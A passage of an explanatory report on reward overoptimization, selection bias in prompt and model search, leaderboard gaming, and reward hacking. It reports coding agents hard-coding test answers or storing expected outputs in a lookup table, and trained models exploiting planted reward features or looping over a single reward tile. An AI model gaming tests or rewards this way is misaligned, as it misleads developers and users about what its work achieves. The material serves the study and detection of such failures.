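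Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already found much the same division for a different kind of selection, which accepts any answer that scores above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average quality of accepted answers returns to where it started as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper bound, the average rises without limit.

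### Tests on real reward models

Gui and colleagues then tested 13 learned reward models on five public sets of tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, the top-scoring eighth of the answers were correct at least as often as the answers overall. The other six combinations all involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

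On MBPP+, using Starling-7B or InternLM2-7B to pick the best of 32 programs reduced the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points compared with random choice, and Nemotron-340B reduced it by about 8. Eurus-RM-7B did best at N = 2 and was 6 points worse at N = 32. The highest-scoring incorrect programs looked more polished than other incorrect ones. They were about 13% longer, and more of them had valid syntax and documentation.

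The remedy was to limit N. If the top-scoring answers in one half of the data were worse than average, the researchers used that half to choose a limit and tested it on the other half. Across the six failing combinations, this raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always using 32 answers.

Checking overall rank accuracy, which is simpler, would have found most of these failures. The six reward models had rank accuracies between 0.39 and 0.54 on the programming problems, so they were close to guessing or worse. Overall rank accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as the tail measure did. The tail measure's main advantage is that it shows at which N the harm begins. Failures were rare, but that is only mildly reassuring because 32 answers is a small search.

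A longer test used 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline when given the question and answer in the normal format. One of them, Tulu-3 8B, did best at N = 4 and lost 6 points by N = 256 when given only the answer, presented as a user's message. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers restored the usual chat format with a placeholder for the question, so the unfamiliar format may have caused it.

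### Measuring optimization without counting trials

Unlike best-of-N, gradient training has no definite number of trials. A run may score a million answers, but it doesn't return one of them. Each batch of scores changes the model's probabilities for all answers, and the next batch of answers comes from the changed model. The final model can produce answers that the original would almost never have given. Entering a million as the number of trials in the formula for the expected maximum would therefore be meaningless, although developers can still count the prompts and finished models they choose among.

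Researchers instead measure how far training has moved the model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(new probability / original probability), over the new model's answers

If every answer the new model gives has become 1,000 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9. For best-of-N it is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

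KL can partly replace the trial count. The expected maximum of N standard normal draws is always below √(2 ln N), and KL gives a similar limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model of training that the average true reward can rise by at most σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, the same argument limits how much training can raise the average error by selecting answers the proxy overrates. At a KL of 5.9, that limit is 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.26 that the formula for the expected maximum gives for 1,000 trials.

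This limit fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward to keep the model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL without being any better than the original. Suppose the original model gives one worthless answer once in a million times, and a flaw in the grader scores it 10,000. If training raises the answer's frequency to once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10. The KL is only 0.006, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers.

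Kwa and colleagues found no sign of such extreme scores in the two open reward models they examined. They also searched for text that one of the models would score as high as possible. If the best text they found had made up 1% of a language model's output, the average score would have risen by only about 0.02, and the change would have required a KL divergence of about 13. They examined the scores rather than the errors, and a stronger search might have found worse cases.

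Capping the reward prevents this failure but can introduce another. Trading profits are themselves heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to consider very large gains or losses.

KL also doesn't measure whether a change is good. A new writing style might raise KL without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change could do a lot of damage. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions became more verbose and added more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. Training logs often average KL over the fragments of text in an answer. If this log did, the KL for a whole answer of 300 fragments would be about 2, which is not especially small. Anyone who sets a KL limit needs to know whether it applies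 to the average per fragment or the total for the whole answer.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how the true reward changes as optimization increases. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

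The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α measures the initial benefit of optimization and β measures how quickly that benefit erodes. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would reach its maximum of 1.25 at a KL of 6.25, or an N of about 1,400, and fall back to zero by a KL of 25. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

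Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

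Independent normal noise can't produce the decline. The researchers attributed it mainly to extremal failure, in which training moves the model toward answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the proxy's errors depend on the quality of the answer, because features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. Both explanations could be true, and the second resembles the case in which bad answers have the largest errors.

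The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgment, so the curves leave out any harm from its flaws. It also had the same architecture as the models that learned from it, so they may have shared some errors.

### What later studies confirmed and changed

Later studies found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) based the reward on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

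The same amount of training can help or do harm, depending on the reward. *MEND* (2026) describes training an image generator in two separate runs of 200 updates, using the same method but different rewards. When the reward was a model called PickScore, the other evaluators' scores improved and then leveled off. When it was a predictor of how attractive an image looks, that predictor's score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other evaluator's score collapsed.

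Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, that 500-fold increase in data would raise the largest gain by only about 40%. The exact form is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests. Their theory also implies that developers should let KL grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The researchers used the gold model to find the best N for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

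Collecting new judgments as the model changes can also delay the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, the 2022 formula implies that splitting the same total distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the gain. Wang and colleagues report that retraining slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the last, which is consistent with the logarithm. Retraining doesn't reduce the share of optimization that selects for luck.

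### False gains that survive sample splitting

Developers fit a reward model to one set of answers and then use it to choose others. Businesses and governments do something similar when they fit a model that predicts outcomes and choose the action with the best prediction. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the predicted gains can be entirely false even when the model is accurate and the analyst has split the data.

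In their example, the action is a number between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The true benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. The past data are unlimited, free of noise and spread evenly over all doses. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, which explains about 96% of the variation in benefit. The line is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts a benefit of 99.5 but the true benefit is 0.

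To guard against luck, an analyst would choose the dose using half of the data, then evaluate that dose with a new model fit to the other half. Here both halves give the same line, so the second model also predicts 99.5. The error comes from misspecification, not luck, because a straight line can't represent the drop, and the optimizer picks the dose where that matters most.

Held-out prices work better for trading strategies because they show roughly what the chosen strategy would have earned, at least for small orders, while a second fitted model gives only another prediction. To expose the false gain, the analyst would have to try a dose of 1, or look closely at the 1% of past doses above 0.99, where the line is too high by about 50 on average. Similarly, a second reward model trained on new comparisons of the original model's answers may repeat the first one's mistakes, so the developer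 needs people to judge the trained model's own answers.

A model flexible enough to represent the truth can fail too. Analysts often shrink a model's coefficients toward zero so that it doesn't fit noise. Suppose nearly all refugees in the past data went to one city, and their education affected their chances of a job equally everywhere. The data contain little evidence about whether education matters only in that city. Shrinkage makes the model treat part of education's effect as specific to that city, so it predicts gains that don't exist from matching refugees to cities by education. The model still predicts past outcomes well, because nearly everyone in the data went to the same city. Enough data would remove this error, unlike the error from the straight line.

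Bastani and colleagues tested this in a simulation of refugee placement with 43 locations. Employment depended on the refugee and on the location but not on the match between them, so no reassignment could raise the overall employment rate while every location was full. They trained several kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 more. The same models predicted that these placements would raise employment by around 60%, similar to the 22–75% gains reported in published studies of real refugees. Evaluating the placements with models fitted to resampled data removed most of the false gain for one kind of model but none of it for another.

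An unbiased method uses only the refugees who had, by chance, gone to the location the new policy would choose, and gives more weight to the rarer placements. With 43 locations, there were few such refugees, and the estimates varied too much to show that the models' precise predictions were false. The simulation doesn't prove that the published gains were false, and one of the research teams has since estimated its gains without relying on a predictive model. But Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from decisions based on a fitted model, and 53 of them had used the weaker method of evaluating those gains with a model.

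## Correcting for selection among prompts, checkpoints and models

Much of the work on an AI system involves no gradient training. For example, a developer might write 20 versions of a prompt, score each on a small set of test questions and keep the best. This closely resembles a backtest search, because the developer can count the candidates and part of the best prompt's score is due to luck.

Scores on a few questions are very noisy. If a prompt's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points on 16 questions and 3.1 points on 256. If 20 equally good prompts had independent errors, the formula for the expected maximum implies that the highest score would overstate true accuracy by about 24 points on 16 questions and 6 points on 256. In practice the bias is smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions and tend to fail on the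 same ones. AI developers can also often reduce the noise by writing or collecting more questions, whereas traders can't obtain more market history.

### What counts as a trial in AI development

As in a backtest search, every candidate that the developer scored and could have picked is a trial.

| What the developer chooses | One trial | Trials that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Each wording scored | Wordings dropped after a glance at a few answers |
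| Checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) | Each copy scored | Copies from abandoned training runs |
| Training settings | Each combination of settings | Repeats with a new random seed, if the best run counts |
| Agent design | Each version of the tools, memory or control code | Reruns of one version, if the best run counts |
| Model to publish on a leaderboard | Each variant tested | Private variants that never appear |

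A trial ledger for such a search would record every candidate, the version it came from, the random seed, the questions used and the decision that followed. It should also keep the result on each question, which corresponds to a strategy's full series of returns. Two prompts that each score 12 out of 16 may have failed on the same four questions or on four entirely different ones, and the total doesn't show which. Checkpoints saved a few training steps apart usually give almost identical answers, so a hundred of them provide far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score.

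### A model that rewrites its own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* studied this kind of search in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instruction. In each round, or generation, the model sees its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a selection set and replaces the current instruction if the best new version scores higher, a rule called greedy acceptance. Every generation uses the same selection set. The researchers also scored instructions on 600 questions held out from the loop.

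Most of the loops used small Qwen models from Alibaba, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

The study's statistical model divides each measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error is the same for all four rewrites, because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same questions. It therefore has no effect on which one wins. If the true gains have a standard deviation of s, and each rewrite's own error has a standard deviation of e, the best rewrite's gain is overstated on average by

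overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for sixteen. If the rewrites are all equally good, s is zero and the overstatement is κ × e, the same as for worthless trading strategies. Luck accounts for a smaller share of the winner's lead when the rewrites truly differ more in quality.

Suppose s and e are both 7 points. Several of the study's models had an s of about 7, and an e of 7 is within the study's range for 16 questions. The overstatement is then 1.03 × 49 / √98, or about 5.1 points. If the rewrites lower accuracy by 10 points on average, the best-scoring of the four will seem to leave accuracy unchanged but will lower it by about 5 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.75 points and the overstatement falls to 0.4 points.

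Accepting only rewrites with a positive measured gain makes the overstatement worse. A rewrite that truly lowers accuracy by 7 points, measured with a standard error of 7 points, has a 16% chance of appearing to help. When it does, the average measured gain is 3.7 points. Such cases matter because most rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4–39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

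The researchers compared the formula, adjusted for acceptance, with 72 rewrites that loops had accepted in their first generation. With 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, it was 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8. Predictions for a single model and task could still be off by several points. The formula also predicted too much overstatement in later generations, after the loop had used the questions to choose its current instruction. A likely reason is that luck has inflated the current instruction's score by then, and the next rewrite has to beat it. The researchers call this lock-in, although they didn't isolate it as the cause.

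### Reported and actual gains

The researchers fixed their main hypotheses and tests before running the confirmatory loops, which covered four model-task combinations with eight random seeds each. The final instruction's score on the selection set exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the reported gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started.

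A larger selection set sometimes also led to a better instruction. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the smaller model's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. The same increase made no clear difference on GSM8K.

Later experiments used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and two published prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. The table compares the percentage-point gains on the selection questions with those on the held-out questions.

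| Search | Task | Reported, 16 questions | Actual, 16 questions | Reported, 256 questions | Actual, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop starting from a good instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop starting from a good instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
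| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA found equally good prompts with 16 questions and with 256, even though the scores it reported were far less accurate with 16. Using fewer questions per candidate let it try many more candidates within the same budget. Searching with a small selection set can therefore be sensible, as long as nobody treats the scores as results. GEPA's developers reported accuracy on separate test sets, so these findings don't undermine their published gains.

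### Stricter acceptance rules

If greedy acceptance lets in harmful rewrites, a stricter rule should help. The confirmatory study tested three such rules. The first required the best rewrite to pass a significance test against the current instruction. The second, a Bayesian rule, used data from earlier runs to estimate each rewrite's true gain and accepted the rewrite only if the estimate was positive. The third chose the best rewrite on half the questions and required it to win on the other half too.

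None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, loops using the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy loops on average, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1. Loops that confirmed on the second half ended 1.6 points below, a difference that could be due to chance. The significance test was much too strict for so few questions. Across 16 runs on TREC, it accepted 3 rewrites while greedy acceptance accepted 41, and accuracy was 7 points lower with the smaller model and 12 points lower with the larger one.

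In an exploratory test of single decisions, each made on fresh questions, the Bayesian rule had beaten greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mostly because it accepted rewrites 8% of the time instead of 44%. Whole runs reuse their questions, and lock-in may already make greedy acceptance reject enough rewrites to leave less for a stricter rule to prevent. Still, on a task like Banking77, where almost no rewrite helped the smaller model, a rule that rejected every rewrite would have done as well as any other.

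### What 64 untouched questions can show

A developer can measure a loop's gain by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on questions the loop has never used. With 64 questions, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 20-generation loop with 16 selection questions uses to score rewrites. In 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the gains the loops reported were too high by 10.8 points on average. Scoring on unused questions removed this bias and cut the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7.

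An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain in those runs, which was 6.2 points. Sixty-four questions are enough to reveal a false gain of 20 points, but confirming a real gain of 3 points would take a few hundred.

Shrinking each winner's lead, as the James–Stein estimator does for trading strategies, needs no extra questions. It reduced the average bias to 0.7 points, but single estimates were still off by 10.7 points. Shrinkage relies on the spread between the rewrites' scores, which doesn't reveal when the selection questions happen to favor all the rewrites and raise their scores together.

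If the developer uses the untouched questions to pick the best of several loops, they become another selection set. The reusable holdout is designed to limit this problem. The study tested only instructions, on tasks with short answers that a program can score, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents built on frontier models. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores still tends to overstate performance for those agents.

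### Reporting a score after an adaptive search

When a search is over, the developer still has to decide which number to publish. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a procedure called SIREN:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates, such as the best ten prompts.
2. Collect evaluation questions that the search did not use, and split them at random into two halves.
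3. Score the shortlist on one half, and turn the scores into weights, so that better candidates get more weight.
4. Apply these weights to the candidates' scores on the other half and add them up.
5. Repeat with other random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap that randomly reweights the questions without rerunning the search. It accounts for each question's effect on both the candidates' weights and their final scores.

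The statistical guarantee requires a fixed shortlist and evaluation questions sampled independently from the kind of task the system will face. It also requires the weights on candidates to change smoothly with their scores. Always picking the top candidate breaks this condition, because a tiny score change can switch the winner. In simulations with two candidates of similar quality, 95% intervals based on picking the top one contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, they did so between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

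Ordinary intervals did much worse after a wide search. Xu, Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 equally good candidates and put a standard 95% interval around the best score. That interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, and it was too high whenever it missed. SIREN's intervals contained the true value in about 94% of those simulations.

These good results are for a weighted mixture of the candidates, which may not be what the developer plans to use. In the main experiments, each candidate's weight was proportional to e^score, with accuracy written as a fraction. Two candidates with accuracies of 30% and 40% would therefore get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, so the reported number is close to the shortlist's plain average. On math questions, one shortlist of ten prompts for Qwen2.5-7B had a weighted value of 21.3%, while its best prompt scored 32.4% on more than 1,200 questions.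 Luck in picking the highest scorer of ten could explain about 2 points of that gap. The rest is a real difference between using the best prompt and using the mixture.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this distinction. When they judged each method by the rule it was meant to evaluate, the plain best score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. The best score did well because the shortlists were short and the evaluation sets were large. A developer who intends to use the top candidate would usually do better to score only that candidate on fresh questions. SIREN is more suitable for someone who will use a weighted mixture or wants to compare such mixtures from searches with different budgets.

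One of the paper's simulations shows why readers need to know how many versions a team tried. It compared two systems of identical quality on 500 questions, one from a team that had tried 50 versions and one from a team that had tried 3. When each team reported its best score, the team with 50 versions scored higher 94% of the time.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies can also search in this way on public leaderboards. On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the same formula that reward models use for human preferences. On its scale, as in chess, a model rated 50 points above another wins about 57% of their comparisons.

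*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Arena let some companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the Arena.

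The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the resulting advantage, reporting a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of either gain would come from selecting a variant that was actually better.

In one of two small tests on the Arena itself, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants with independent errors would gain about 22 points by luck. That could move a model up several places, but it is well below the simulated gains.

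In the other test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and the 38-point gap is probably not all luck. This supports the best defense of private testing, which is that users get a model they like better when a company finds and releases the variant they prefer. The defense fails if the company releases a different version from the one it tested, and Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed the two would match.

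The researchers first asked the Arena's operators about unequal treatment in November 2024, concerned that some models appeared in far more comparisons than others. The next month, the operators published a policy that promised consistent sampling. In early 2025, however, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI still appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

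Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each company to about three private variants at a time. The published scores would form a trial ledger that anyone could use to correct the winner's rating. Another solution would be to base the public rating only on votes cast after the company has chosen a variant. This would remove luck from the winner's lead and keep any real advantage, without anyone having to count the variants.

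### What a corrected benchmark score establishes

Suppose a developer tries 50 prompts on 256 questions. Their average accuracy is 62% and the best scores 70%. If the prompts were equally good, with independent errors, each score would have a standard error of 3 points and the best would be expected to reach about 69%. The winner's lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better than the others. With 2,500 questions, the best of 50 equally good prompts would be expected to reach only about 64%, so a score of 70% would be strong evidence. Deflation can show that one candidate is better than the rest at earning points on questions of this kind.

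Correcting for selection can't establish that the points gained measure what the developer wants. In the TREC experiments, the researchers wrote an instruction that defined all 50 question types, and it raised the smallest model's accuracy by less than one point. The prompt-search loops raised it by far more, and their best instructions included worked examples and rules about the format of the answer. The scoring program looked for an exact label on the first line, and otherwise took the last label mentioned. Some of the gain may therefore come from answering in a form the program could read. A test on held-out questions would still include all of that gain if the same program scored them.

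Singh and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model on data from the Arena. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Correcting for the number of variants would not remove this gain, because it isn't due to luck. The gain is a real improvement for a company that wants to please people who write such prompts, but a customer who reads the score as a measure of general ability would be misled.

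## Held-out tests and live trials for trained models

A held-out test exposes reward hacking only if it differs from the training test in whatever the model is exploiting. Two studies of coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, used different kinds of held-out tests and reached different conclusions about how useful those tests were.

### Random held-out tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, a file for its solution, the test cases and the script that ran them. It could read and edit every file, so it could easily copy the expected answers into its program (hard-coding) or change the tests. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. They also asked language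 models to judge the solutions, checked whether the test files had changed, and reviewed flagged cases by hand.

Nine of the problems had faulty tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several correct answers. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI together submitted 435 solutions to the other 145. Nine of those solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Two of the nine were hard-coded, and three used heuristics, shortcuts that work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

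Three more heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed every visible and held-out test. Some hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out results didn't flag them either. Language models that read the code caught nearly all the clear cases, and Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little. But they mainly reviewed solutions that at least one method had flagged, so their counts would leave out any hack that every method missed.

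Hard-coding is deliberate, but held-out tests expose it as they expose luck, because answers copied from the visible tests don't work on new ones. A heuristic exploits a pattern in the test inputs, and held-out tests drawn at random from the same set will usually share that pattern. A heuristic that is right on 95% of such tests has a 60% chance of passing ten held-out ones. If the tests never include the inputs it gets wrong, it will pass any number of them. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that LiveCodeBench's tests don't always cover everything a correct program must do.

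### Tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests check features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The written specification requires the features to work together, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

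The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but many did much worse on the held-out tests. With Claude Code, the average gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the search chose which version to improve next. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The fit had an R² of only 0.21, so code size predicts a task's gap poorly.

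Three of the programs show which flaws a random holdout would have caught:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Would more tests of the visible kind expose the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that stored the expected outputs | 97% | 0% | Yes |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | Probably not |
| C compiler that Claude built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | No |

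A Codex agent made the first compiler by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saving the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Earlier in the same search, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Almost any new test would have exposed the lookup table, so a random holdout like EvilGenie's would have been enough.

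In the database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. New tests of single features would miss this bug, as the old ones did, because it involves two features working together.

Claude's C compiler, which was not built for SpecBench, passed all of the more than 900 C programs in a standard suite its developers used to test it. But it failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests, nearly always because it accepted invalid programs. The standard suite checks only valid programs, so adding more of them would not have revealed the problem.

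The two studies therefore don't conflict. New tests of the same kind can expose memorized answers and lucky results, but they repeat any flaw in the original tests. Tests of a different kind can expose such a flaw if the designer guesses where it might be. SpecBench caught the missing error checks only because 61 of its held-out tests used invalid programs.

### Reward hacking or honest failure

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure. If each feature independently fails 5% of the time, a program would pass 95% of visible tests that use one feature each and 77% of held-out tests that combine five, without any hacking. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap mostly measured ability. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that didn't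 work together or from unusual cases.

The researchers also expanded the visible set with tests that combined features. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could do the work but had lacked the incentive. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The agents may not have been able to build those programs.

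In an earlier study by the same group, included in the SpecBench paper, agents optimized small programs for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether training a full model with those programs also became faster. The success rate on the small programs exceeded that in full training by 26 percentage points after 10 steps of search and by 58 after 100. This suggests that later optimization increasingly produced gains that didn't carry over. However, the figures also count genuine speedups that were too small to matter in full training. If a program takes up 1% of the training time, making it faster can save at most 1%.

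A gap between scores on the visible and held-out tests shows that the visible score is misleading, but it doesn't show that the agent cheated. A customer deciding whether to use a program may not care why its visible score was too high. The developer needs to know, because better tests can correct a bad incentive but won't give the agent an ability it lacks.

### Training runs with a known true reward

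Two studies from June 2026 trained models in settings where the researchers could follow the intended reward alongside the proxy.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to follow instructions and answer health questions. The clean reward was a larger model's score of each answer against a rubric. The proxy reward added 0.5 to this score whenever the answer contained a planted feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Training used only the proxy, but the researchers recorded both rewards.

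The model learned to exploit the planted feature in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The proxy kept rising in those runs while the clean reward leveled off or fell. On a health benchmark, training without a planted feature raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started sooner when good answers early in training already tended to contain the planted feature, because rewarding those answers also reinforced the feature. Good answers to health questions rarely contained self-praise, and the model took about 460 steps to start exploiting it. A few hundred steps without hacking are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

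Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking with two measures, each averaged over five steps: the gap between the proxy and the clean reward, and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature. They put the start at the step where both passed a threshold, such as 0.10 for the gap and 20% for the share. That step depended on the thresholds, and for one feature it varied between 301 and 443. The rule also doesn't require the clean reward to fall. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that about 20% of all answers have the feature. Developers of a real system usually couldn't apply the rule as it stands, because they wouldn't know which feature to count.

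The clean reward still depended on a language model's scoring. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, avoided this by using simple grid games in which a program calculates the intended reward exactly. In one game, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track. Its visible reward comes from entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden reward measures its progress around the track.

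The visible reward was almost the same for a useless strategy and a nearly perfect one. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, and they finished training with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the game and earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48.

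Before training, the smaller models scored poorly on both rewards and didn't show this gap, so training produced it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration. The models found the shortcut at once and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Giving credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt and providing a longer history didn't help in the games where the researchers tried them.

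A gap between visible and hidden reward can also open while a model is improving. In another game, taking a shortcut lowers the agent's visible reward only when a supervisor is present. During training, the 14-billion-parameter model's visible reward rose to about 40 and its hidden reward to about 25. Stopping the run as soon as a gap appeared would have lost a real improvement.

### Monitoring a run with a second grader

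Developers of real systems have no hidden reward to consult, but they can have a second grader score the model during training and never use its scores as a reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, a cheap model graded every answer for training, while a model that cost 20 times as much graded answers to held-out prompts every 20 steps.

The most useful sign of reward hacking is the training score rising while the second grader's score falls. If one grader always scores 20 points higher than the other, there will be a 20-point gap even when nothing is wrong, but this constant bias can't make the scores move in opposite directions. A bias that changes with the model's style could, so reading the answers also helps. In *Rubric Dropout*, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

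Someone watching only the training reward may never see a reason to stop training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak grader and checked them with a panel of three stronger ones. The weak grader's scores were highest at or near the end of training, while the panel's scores peaked partway through.

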